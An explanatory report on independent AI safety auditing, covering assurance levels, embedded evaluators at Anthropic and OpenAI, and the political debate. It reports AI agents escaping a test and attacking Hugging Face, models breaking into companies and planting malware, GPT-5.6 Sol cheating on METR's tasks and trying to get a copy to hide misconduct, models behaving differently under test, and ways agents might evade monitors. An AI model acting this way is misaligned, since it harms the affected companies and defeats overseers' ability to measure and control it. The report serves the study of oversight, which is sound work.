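# Independent third-party AI safety auditors: the case for and against, and the split between accelerationists and national-security hawks

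## What a third-party AI safety auditor is, and why the question became urgent

A third-party AI safety auditor is a person or organisation outside an AI company that checks the company's models or safety practices against a stated standard and gives a conclusion. The role is similar to that of an accountant who examines a listed company's books for investors who will never see them. AI companies also hold information they cannot safely publish, such as how a model might help someone build a weapon, so outsiders who want to know how dangerous a model is must take the company's word or rely on someone who has examined the model.

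Only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work, Andrew Freedman estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Freedman heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for laws on the subject. NPR reported at the end of September 2026 that no law yet required AI companies to give any of these organisations access.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. The developer is the company that trains the model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the two developers at the centre of the argument over auditors.

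Both keep the trained parameters of their best models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) private. Other developers publish theirs, and anyone can run or change these "open-weight" models. Brundage and colleagues designed their auditing scheme for closed models and say that only part of it carries over to open-weight ones. This limit matters because many of the leading open-weight models come from China.

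An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. The evaluator typically gives the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses its responses for dangerous skills, such as breaking into a computer network, or bad conduct, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. An audit is broader, may include an evaluation, and ends in a verdict. The auditor examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to establish whether the claims are true and whether the organisation meets the relevant standard. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues add the condition that the auditor has "deep, secure access to non-public information", without which they think an outsider can offer little assurance. They include staff of several evaluation groups, so the definition comes partly from people who would do the auditing.

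The difference between the two words matters in practice. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, ran early trials on OpenAI's GPT-4 and on Claude, and afterwards asked people not to describe them as audits. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that the work fell under non-disclosure agreements, that METR had no right to tell outsiders what it had found, and that nobody formally expected the results to affect whether the company released the model. Under those terms, even a technically excellent test can give the public nothing to rely on.

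An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator with continuing, employee-like access inside a developer. In practice this means an office, an access badge and a company laptop, according to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*. Most outside evaluators see a model when it is nearly finished. An embedded one can observe its training, follow release decisions and talk to staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic also concedes that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

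Under Fathom's plan, the government would set safety goals and license private bodies, known as independent verification organisations, to certify that developers meet them. A developer that chose to take part would gain some protection from lawsuits, and a verification body that failed to secure the goals could lose its licence. Keller Scholl, a policy researcher who opposes the plan, describes it in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*.

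People often talk about "licensing" both auditors and models, but a country could do either without the other. Licensing models means requiring developers to get permission before releasing them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* in June 2026 that a supposedly voluntary federal testing programme had become a licensing system for models in all but name. He wrote that the administration had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's Fable, and that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. He also complained that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

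### Who does the checking

Developers are the first to evaluate their own models, and no outsider knows those models as well. When they release a model, they publish some of the results in a document called a system card, though often with little detail on how they reached them. But the same company that decides how much risk is too much also wants to ship before its rivals do, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, contrasts this with medicine, where drug companies must run their trials under a public regulator's framework.

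A developer can also hire a contractor, though even an honest and competent one may have good reason to keep the client happy. In September 2026 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards from the inside. Anthropic pays for the work directly, although it says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture also has a separate deal with Anthropic to promote its tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

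An independent body has no such client. People disagree about how independent it must be, but on the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, proposed a minimum. AFP reported that they asked that no frontier developer own or govern the evaluator, that the two have no other significant business together, and that no payment depend on the findings. Accenture's promotional work for Anthropic seems hard to reconcile with these conditions. METR comes closer to meeting them, since it says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. But METR has disclosed that it has an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies, because they give it access to unreleased models and let it use their products without paying for all the computing power.

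Government institutes are the remaining kind. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Neither depends on a developer for its budget. Hatheway notes, however, that CAISI works through voluntary agreements and concentrates on national security risks. Ball wrote in June that senior officials had dismissed CAISI's new head within days of hiring him, and that its staff had reportedly spent much of the spring under a stop-work order.

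These categories describe who controls and pays the checker, which doesn't determine how much the checker gets to see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. METR says this team is financially independent, whereas Accenture's team, which is also embedded, is paid by the company it checks.

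Among the non-governmental groups, three names recur:

- METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, tests how long and complex a task an AI system can complete by itself, and investigates incidents in which systems have misbehaved. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.
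- Apollo Research specialises in deception: whether a model hides what it is doing from the people who oversee it.
- Transluce, a research nonprofit, builds tools for examining how AI systems behave. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group.

All of them are much smaller than the companies they examine. Until the summer of 2026, they worked in what CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) called a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry.

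### How a specialist matter became a political one

In July 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step human direction) escaped from a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic later disclosed further incidents. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and promised to embed outside evaluators in his company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, said Amodei was right. On 29 September President Trump presented a voluntary accord in which executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.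 On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at the start of December at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

AI's role in deciding that election is less clear than its prominence afterwards suggests. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Yet AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* attributes the result to high prices, the war with Iran and worries about corruption. News India Times' *Voters punish Trump with historic swing to Democrats; Ramaswamy defeated in Ohio* reports another survey of voters, in which the top issues were the economy, health care and Iran. These findings are compatible, since voters can care a good deal about AI and still care more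 about other issues.

The NBC question also combined two separable issues. Data centres, which are large buildings full of computers, consume land and electricity, and they had provoked local anger of their own. That anger hurt the Republican senator Jon Husted in Ohio, according to Mint's *US midterm election results*, and in Texas the incoming Democratic governor has called for a halt to new projects until the state has stronger rules. The writer Jasmine Sun, speaking in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, described a general distrust of AI that began with data centres and was then joined by fear of misbehaving agents. That seems a fair account of why politicians now want to act on AI, but it is weak evidence that voters want auditors in particular. Any bill must also get past Trump, who has promised to veto what the Democrats send him.

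### Accelerationists and national-security hawks

The two most important camps in the dispute over auditors are both influential among Republicans, so the dispute does not split neatly into left and right. Both camps are suspicious of anything that might cause the United States to lose its lead in AI.

Accelerationists believe AI should be developed as fast as possible, with few legal restraints. They expect it to improve medicine, raise living standards and take over dangerous work, so they think delay harms people too, even if nobody can identify them. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a prominent accelerationist, argued in a widely read 2023 essay that earlier waves of automation had created more jobs than they destroyed and that fears of human extinction were overblown. He also co-founded Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who want to regulate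 AI, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*.

A national-security hawk judges AI policy first by how it affects the United States' power and safety against rivals, above all China. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, is one example. In November he released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers while members of both parties were pressing for tighter controls. Hawks like Mast don't object in principle to the government restricting what technology companies do.

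Many people fit both labels or fit one awkwardly. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wants rapid development and American dominance over China, and regards each as a means to the other. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, shares the accelerationists' dislike of regulation, but hawks attack him for his long campaign to sell chips to China. Steve Bannon, once Trump's strategist, wants to cut China off from American AI and to slow AI down under a national regulator, a combination that no accelerationist could accept. Amodei himself says that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, calls for both more openness about AI research done by AI systems and a longer American lead over China.

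### The two main objections

One objection to outside auditors is regulatory capture, in which a rule or regulator comes to serve the firms it governs instead of the public. An auditor that needs a developer's money or goodwill may learn to find what the developer wants, which is Scholl's complaint about a market in licensed verifiers. Alternatively, the leading developers may welcome demanding rules because smaller competitors cannot afford to meet them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, a group that campaigns against monopoly, accepts in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that much of the concern about safety is sincere. He also observes that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending huge sums while cheaper open-weight models, many of them Chinese, catch up. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White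 House officials consider the existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies.

The other objection is that audits could weaken the American lead over China. Trump has said that the United States leads China in AI and that he wants to keep it that way, adding that "whoever wins AI, wins". Beijing dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a Cold War playbook, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. An audit that only produces a report takes some of a developer's time and money, which seems unlikely to lose a superpower its lead. The objection is stronger when a bad finding can trigger an emergency pause, meaning an order or decision to stop training, release or use of a model at short notice because of danger. If American developers stop and Chinese ones continue, the pause may give China the lead without removing the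 danger. But if a bad finding can never have consequences, a developer has little reason to fear the auditor.

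## What auditors examine and how they reach a finding

An audit of a frontier developer follows much the same order as a financial audit. The auditor and the developer agree on the claim to check. The auditor then obtains access, gathers evidence and judges it, and the developer can correct factual errors before the auditor reports. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar sequence but note that the field has no agreed, detailed criteria for judging a frontier developer. Terms vary between engagements, and much of the practical experience comes from a small number of exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI, many of them by METR.

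### Agreeing on the claim

Auditors need a narrow claim to examine, because it is unclear what would count as evidence against the bare statement that a model is "safe". In 2025, for example, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, which meant acting on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. The claim covered use inside and outside the company, as well as future models within a stated range. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument.

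An auditor can also compare a developer's conduct with a standard, such as a law, industry practice or the developer's own published safety policy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do both, and to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI, though no single audit has to cover everything.

The main danger at this stage is that the scope leaves out a serious risk. An auditor might examine only the model that a developer is about to release, while the developer's own staff are already using a more capable one. The auditor's finding could be right about the first model even if the second poses a serious risk. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to widen the scope when they find something concerning. They also suggest writing down the questions, measures and pass marks before testing starts, which makes it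 harder for anyone to change the standard after seeing the results.

### What different kinds of access allow

What an auditor can conclude depends heavily on what the developer lets them see. With only the public version of a model, they can test roughly what an ordinary user would encounter. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains why that isn't enough. Safeguards may hide what the model could do if someone bypassed them, and usage limits may stop the auditor from repeating a test often enough to get a reliable result. If the auditor also has to wait for the release, the public can already use the model by the time the auditor finds a dangerous capability.

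A developer can instead supply a version that does not refuse requests and switch off the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. The auditor can then estimate the worst case, and compare it with the ordinary version to get some idea of how much the safeguards achieve. Charnock and colleagues still call this "black-box" access if the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs, and perhaps its written reasoning. "Grey-box" access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, which can make measurements less noisy. With "white-box" access the auditor can inspect all of the model's inner workings and train it further, which may bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss.

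In addition to this evidence about the model, auditors use internal documents and staff to learn about the company. From release checklists, decision records and incident reports, they can work out whether people followed the company's policy. The documents are of limited use without the staff, according to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

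An auditor with access to the training process can also see what behaviour the developer rewarded and how the model changed during training, and so investigate whether training encouraged it to deceive people. Examining only the finished model may not reveal this. If the developer also keeps good records of how its chips were used, an auditor can check whether it trained another large model without disclosing it. Brundage and colleagues say that accounting for chip use is technically hard, and that less thorough auditors will probably have to take the developer's word that there was no such model.

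Time also limits what auditors can examine. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They describe more than 20 working days as the generous end of the range for evaluations. An auditor in a hurry can run existing tests but has little chance to design new ones or find out why a test failed.

Developers have reason to be careful about access. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Secure rooms, company laptops and confidentiality agreements can reduce the risk. If a developer still refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the developer, as financial auditors do.

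Four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how far readers can rely on a finding, based on the auditors' access, time and methods. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Typical access and duration | What the auditor can detect | What can still escape | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; several versions of a model, safeguards on and off; a little internal information | Dangerous skills that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Skills that need expert prompting; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
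| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; some model internals, logs, decision records, interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
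| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

A level describes how confident the auditor is in a finding, even if the finding is that a developer's safeguards are very poor. The important change comes at AAL-3, because at lower levels the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively lying. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level anyone was reaching. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year and recommended it for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only after significant investment.

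### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every frontier developer host a team of embedded evaluators to check that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models' alignment, meaning whether they pursue the aims their developers intend. Amodei cites a precedent from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. He regards embedded evaluators as the way to verify any promise to slow down, since an outsider who sees only finished products would struggle to tell whether a company had kept it.

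In a small earlier trial, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to test the system that monitors its internal AI agents. The researchers saw code and documents and talked to some of the technical staff. They were escorted on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several ways agents might have escaped monitoring or security limits, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary.

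Anthropic's arrangement goes further, giving a six-person METR team roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, because the evaluators may also work for other companies. It also says that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague, and that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team is doing.

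Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of the three tiers Anthropic has set up. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. By November, Amodei was proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to write embedded evaluators into law.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside groups, each with a limited task:

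- Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the central question as whether models try to subvert the methods that people use to align and control them, or to align and control their successors. The team will look for this in training, in tests and in the models that OpenAI's staff use, and will ask whether anyone could spot the relevant reasoning.
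- Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, including how well they capture deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success.
- Goodfire, a research lab that studies what happens inside models, will analyse them during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. That makes it sound more like a technical partner than an auditor.

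OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls these groups pilot assessors, but their access is narrower than "embedded" might suggest. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo speaks to, and that Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's work would be less extensive than METR's published proposal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of groups but argues, apparently correctly given the published terms, that the scheme falls short of Sam Altman's September promise to match Anthropic.

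Anthropic's arrangement looks like AAL-2 with some of the continuity of AAL-3. It can't be AAL-3 while METR lacks the authority to examine everything. The small number of auditors is another weakness. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that six people could not audit a frontier developer and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. His firm works in AI security, so he may have an interest in a bigger market for this kind of work. But his point is hard to dispute, because auditors with an employee's access have as much to read as an employee and also need to design tests.

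### Gathering the evidence

Once they have access, auditors can check a developer's claims by running their own tests, repeating a sample of the developer's tests, trying to break the safeguards, and comparing what managers say in interviews with the logs. They also need to confirm that the model they are testing is the one customers use. They must keep their test questions confidential, because the results are worthless if the developer has trained the model on them, even by accident. Brundage and colleagues suggest planting recognisable text in the test material so that auditors can later detect whether a developer has trained on it.

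Auditors may have far more material than they can read. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent a total of six days on site investigating what OpenAI's agents had done. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers, according to Mother Jones. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More staff and more days would help, but auditors of systems that produce text faster than people can read it will probably always depend on software to some extent.

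An auditor may also see unpublished evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, says the report relied substantially on unpublished material, including in-house tests of AI research skills, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and an internal survey on the use of models. METR tried to say wherever this material had influenced its conclusions, but readers cannot check those conclusions for themselves, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold the material.

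### A measurement that depends on a scoring rule

Auditors must then interpret the evidence, and even a single number can require a good deal of judgement. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that length means the time a person would need, not how long the model runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR estimates the time horizon from the pattern of the model's successes and failures.

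GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or does something that the task forbids, and it detected a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate then depended on what METR did with those attempts, as METR (2026) reported in June:

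| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Each way of handling the cheating can be defended. An employer who wants working software gains nothing from a model that cheats, so it makes sense to count cheating as failure. But the model might have been able to solve the task honestly and taken the shortcut because it was there, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Counting cheating as success credits the model for finding a hole in the test, which may take real skill, but not the skill the task was supposed to measure. Discarding the attempts favors neither view, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it most needed. The resulting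 interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and that the model fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety policy. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. That seems a reasonable judgement, and METR was open about its reasoning. But someone who read only that the model scored 11.3 hours would not know how much the figure depended on a scoring rule, or that the conclusion rested partly on the developer's data.

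METR thinks the rate of cheating can vary too, depending on how the instructions are worded. An auditor who wanted to know whether GPT-5.6 Sol could be trusted to work unsupervised might learn more from the cheating than from any of the time horizons.

### Corrections and the report

Developers know their systems better than outside auditors do, so an auditor who never shows them a draft will publish avoidable mistakes. But checking a draft for errors can turn into negotiating the verdict. Brundage and colleagues want the developer to comment only at set points, with its objections on the record and an arbitrator for disputes the two sides can't settle. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report shows one way to keep the process visible. METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report, and listed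 the differences between the two reviews in an appendix.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked some of those conclusions.

A good report states what the auditor examined and left out, the level of assurance, the conclusion, the reasoning and any recommended fixes. Brundage and colleagues would send the full version to the company's board and in some cases to a regulator, while the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. If the public version leaves out the limits on access, readers may take a narrow finding for a broad one. Apollo secured OpenAI's permission to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work, which helps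 prevent this.

### Where the tests give out

Better access would not have made the time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol reliable. METR's tasks take people at most about a day, so once a model can do nearly all of them, the results show that it is very capable but not how capable. An estimate of 71 or 270 hours extrapolates far beyond the length of any task METR gave the model. Harder and longer tasks would help for a while, but someone has to write them and measure how long they take a person, and each new generation of models may be able to do nearly all of them too.

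Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In August 2026 Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The differences were slight on average, but a model that thought it was dealing with an employee of an AI company usually reasoned longer and more critically, and answered more carefully. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that this no longer happens with newer models, and that the field does not really know how to solve the problem. Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it has no reason to think that anyone is watching. Steinhardt objects that this won't help people anticipate new problems. Both points seem right, so an auditor would probably want samples of real use as well as artificial tests.

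This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about being in a test environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR took some comfort from this, because a company that could catch such obvious misbehaviour and was willing to report it would probably catch worse. But METR added that a future model that misbehaved much less might be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. An outsider who tests only the finished model cannot tell an honest model from one that has become better at hiding misbehaviour. This is perhaps the best technical argument for letting evaluators watch training.

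The system can also change before the auditor has finished. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards on GPT-5.5, an earlier model. It also said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber attack on the safeguards that OpenAI had verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test that final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word. OpenAI was also expanding its monitoring system while METR and Redwood were testing it last summer, and they assessed the system as it was when they arrived.

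One response is to say in advance which changes would leave a finding valid. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, METR relied on its earlier conclusion that small improvements to GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain serious risks. It argued that the new model was such an improvement, with no critical changes to its architecture, its training incentives or what it could act on. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have a certificate lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. They would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review each major release or incident when it happens, and use software to monitor whatever changes daily. But nobody has agreed on how large a change should cancel a certificate. If the threshold is too low, auditors will never finish, and if it is too high, a developer can keep its certificate for a model that no longer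 resembles the one audited.

### What an auditor can certify without a good measurement

An auditor who cannot say how capable a model is can still use records and interviews to check what the company did. These can show whether it ran the tests its policy required before the release, whether the right person saw the results and signed off, and whether customers get the same safeguards that the company tested. Brundage and colleagues give as a typical AAL-2 conclusion that the auditor repeated the company's internal tests and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure. An auditor can reach that conclusion without estimating the model's time horizon.

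Auditors can also test a company's defences directly. METR staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, and later did the same at OpenAI. Such tests can show that a particular attack works even when nobody knows how likely a model is to attempt it.

METR took a broader approach in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether these agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", operating outside the company's control. It judged that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them very robust. This is still a judgement about capability, but it also draws on what the agents can access and how well the company monitors them, so the conclusion does not depend on any single test score.

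A company can also follow a bad policy. If the policy requires a test that is too easy, an auditor can confirm that the company ran the test and that the model passed, but the public will be no safer. Auditing is harder when the policy is sensible but nobody can measure whether a model has crossed its threshold. Suppose a developer promises to hold back any model that could automate AI research, and its next model, like GPT-5.6 Sol, gets very different results under different scoring rules. An auditor can certify that the developer ran the required tests and considered the results, but has to choose a scoring rule to judge whether the developer kept its promise.

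## The case for outside auditors

Supporters make five arguments for outside auditors. Some hold for a nonprofit with good access, but others hold only if the auditor has a government licence or if rival companies accept the same checks.

### Developers know the most and may prefer to say little

A developer sees far more of what its models do than anyone else, but it has reasons to play down what it sees. A frank account of a dangerous model could delay a release, worry customers or invite a lawsuit. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that the same companies run the safety tests, decide which failures matter and choose what to tell the public. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, helped come up with the idea of independent verification organisations.

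Supporters' best example is Anthropic. After OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic went back through its records and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, because a contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access. The models took data in one break-in and left malware behind in another. Nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic could not have disclosed break-ins it didn't know about, so this is a slightly different problem from concealment. An auditor might have found them sooner, but only by searching logs that the company had seen no reason to search.

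Freedman and Hadfield add that outsiders cannot independently tell whether a developer's safety practices are excellent or mediocre. Insurers therefore have no trusted basis for pricing the risk of a catastrophe, and careful developers get little reward.

Developers' claims about danger need checking even if developers gain by exaggerating it rather than understating it, as some critics imply. Amodei says that Anthropic's warnings have led to accusations of hype and of seeking regulatory capture.

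A more serious reply is that the developer's advantage in knowledge also limits the auditor. Hatheway notes that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier models work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into the private sector. An outsider who knows less than the developer, and sees only what the developer shows, may just make the developer's account seem more credible. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes how California's frontier AI law tries to deal with this. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, because they have the expertise, while government bodies check the claims. Checking a claim usually takes less expertise than producing one, so this could work well for questions such as whether a company's logs match its account of an incident. It is less promising for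 finding out whether a model is hiding an ability, because the developer may not know either.

### Rivals need a way to check each other

Suppose two developers both think slower progress would be safer, and each would slow down if it could be sure the other was doing the same. Neither can see what the other is training, so each continues at full speed in case the other is cheating. An outside auditor with access to both could confirm that each was keeping its promise to slow down, without revealing trade secrets.

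This is a large part of Amodei's case for embedded evaluators. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent the time on alignment. He also warns that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

Verification is enough only if every developer prefers joint restraint. If one would rather race ahead while the others wait, an auditor can expose it but not stop it, so the agreement also needs a penalty. The auditor must also be able to catch a company that is trying to deceive it, which means AAL-3 or higher on Brundage and colleagues' scale. Even METR's team inside Anthropic falls short of that level, and a pact would require audits at that level for every serious rival.

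Some of those rivals are Chinese. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that if only American companies slowed down, the danger would come instead from Chinese models, which would catch up and eventually pull ahead. Amodei proposes to address this by combining export controls on chips with a deal between governments. But evaluators at American companies cannot tell anyone what a Chinese developer is training. They could support an agreement among a few American developers, which would have some value, but much less than global restraint.

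### Private specialists may adapt faster than an agency

In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Hadfield rejects the option of giving more money to CAISI, the government's existing testing body, because the necessary tests don't exist yet. Researchers can learn a lot by probing a model, but they can't say when they have done enough to call it safe, and they will have to rebuild their methods as models gain new abilities. She expects a market for licensed verifiers to draw money and talent into research on testing, which now depends heavily on small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce and on whatever access they can negotiate.

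Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, also start from the observation that AI changes quickly and government institutions adapt slowly. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, proposes something similar in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. An industry-backed body under federal oversight would set standards and verify voluntary audits, an arrangement he calls "nimble". Google develops AI itself, so its preference for audits it can decline is not surprising.

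Private auditors can probably hire faster than a government department and pay more. But they have to compete for the same people as the developers, who can pay even more, and flexible hiring won't produce experienced auditors if hardly any exist. Fathom, the plan's leading advocate, acknowledges in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that the field is "still young" and does not yet provide the trust that AI requires.

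Hadfield also describes independent verification as a "crash test" of the product, but her point about missing tests weakens the comparison. Crash tests are useful because engineers already know what to measure. The first licensed verifiers would have to invent their methods while selling certificates based on them, and would have a commercial reason to judge the methods ready.

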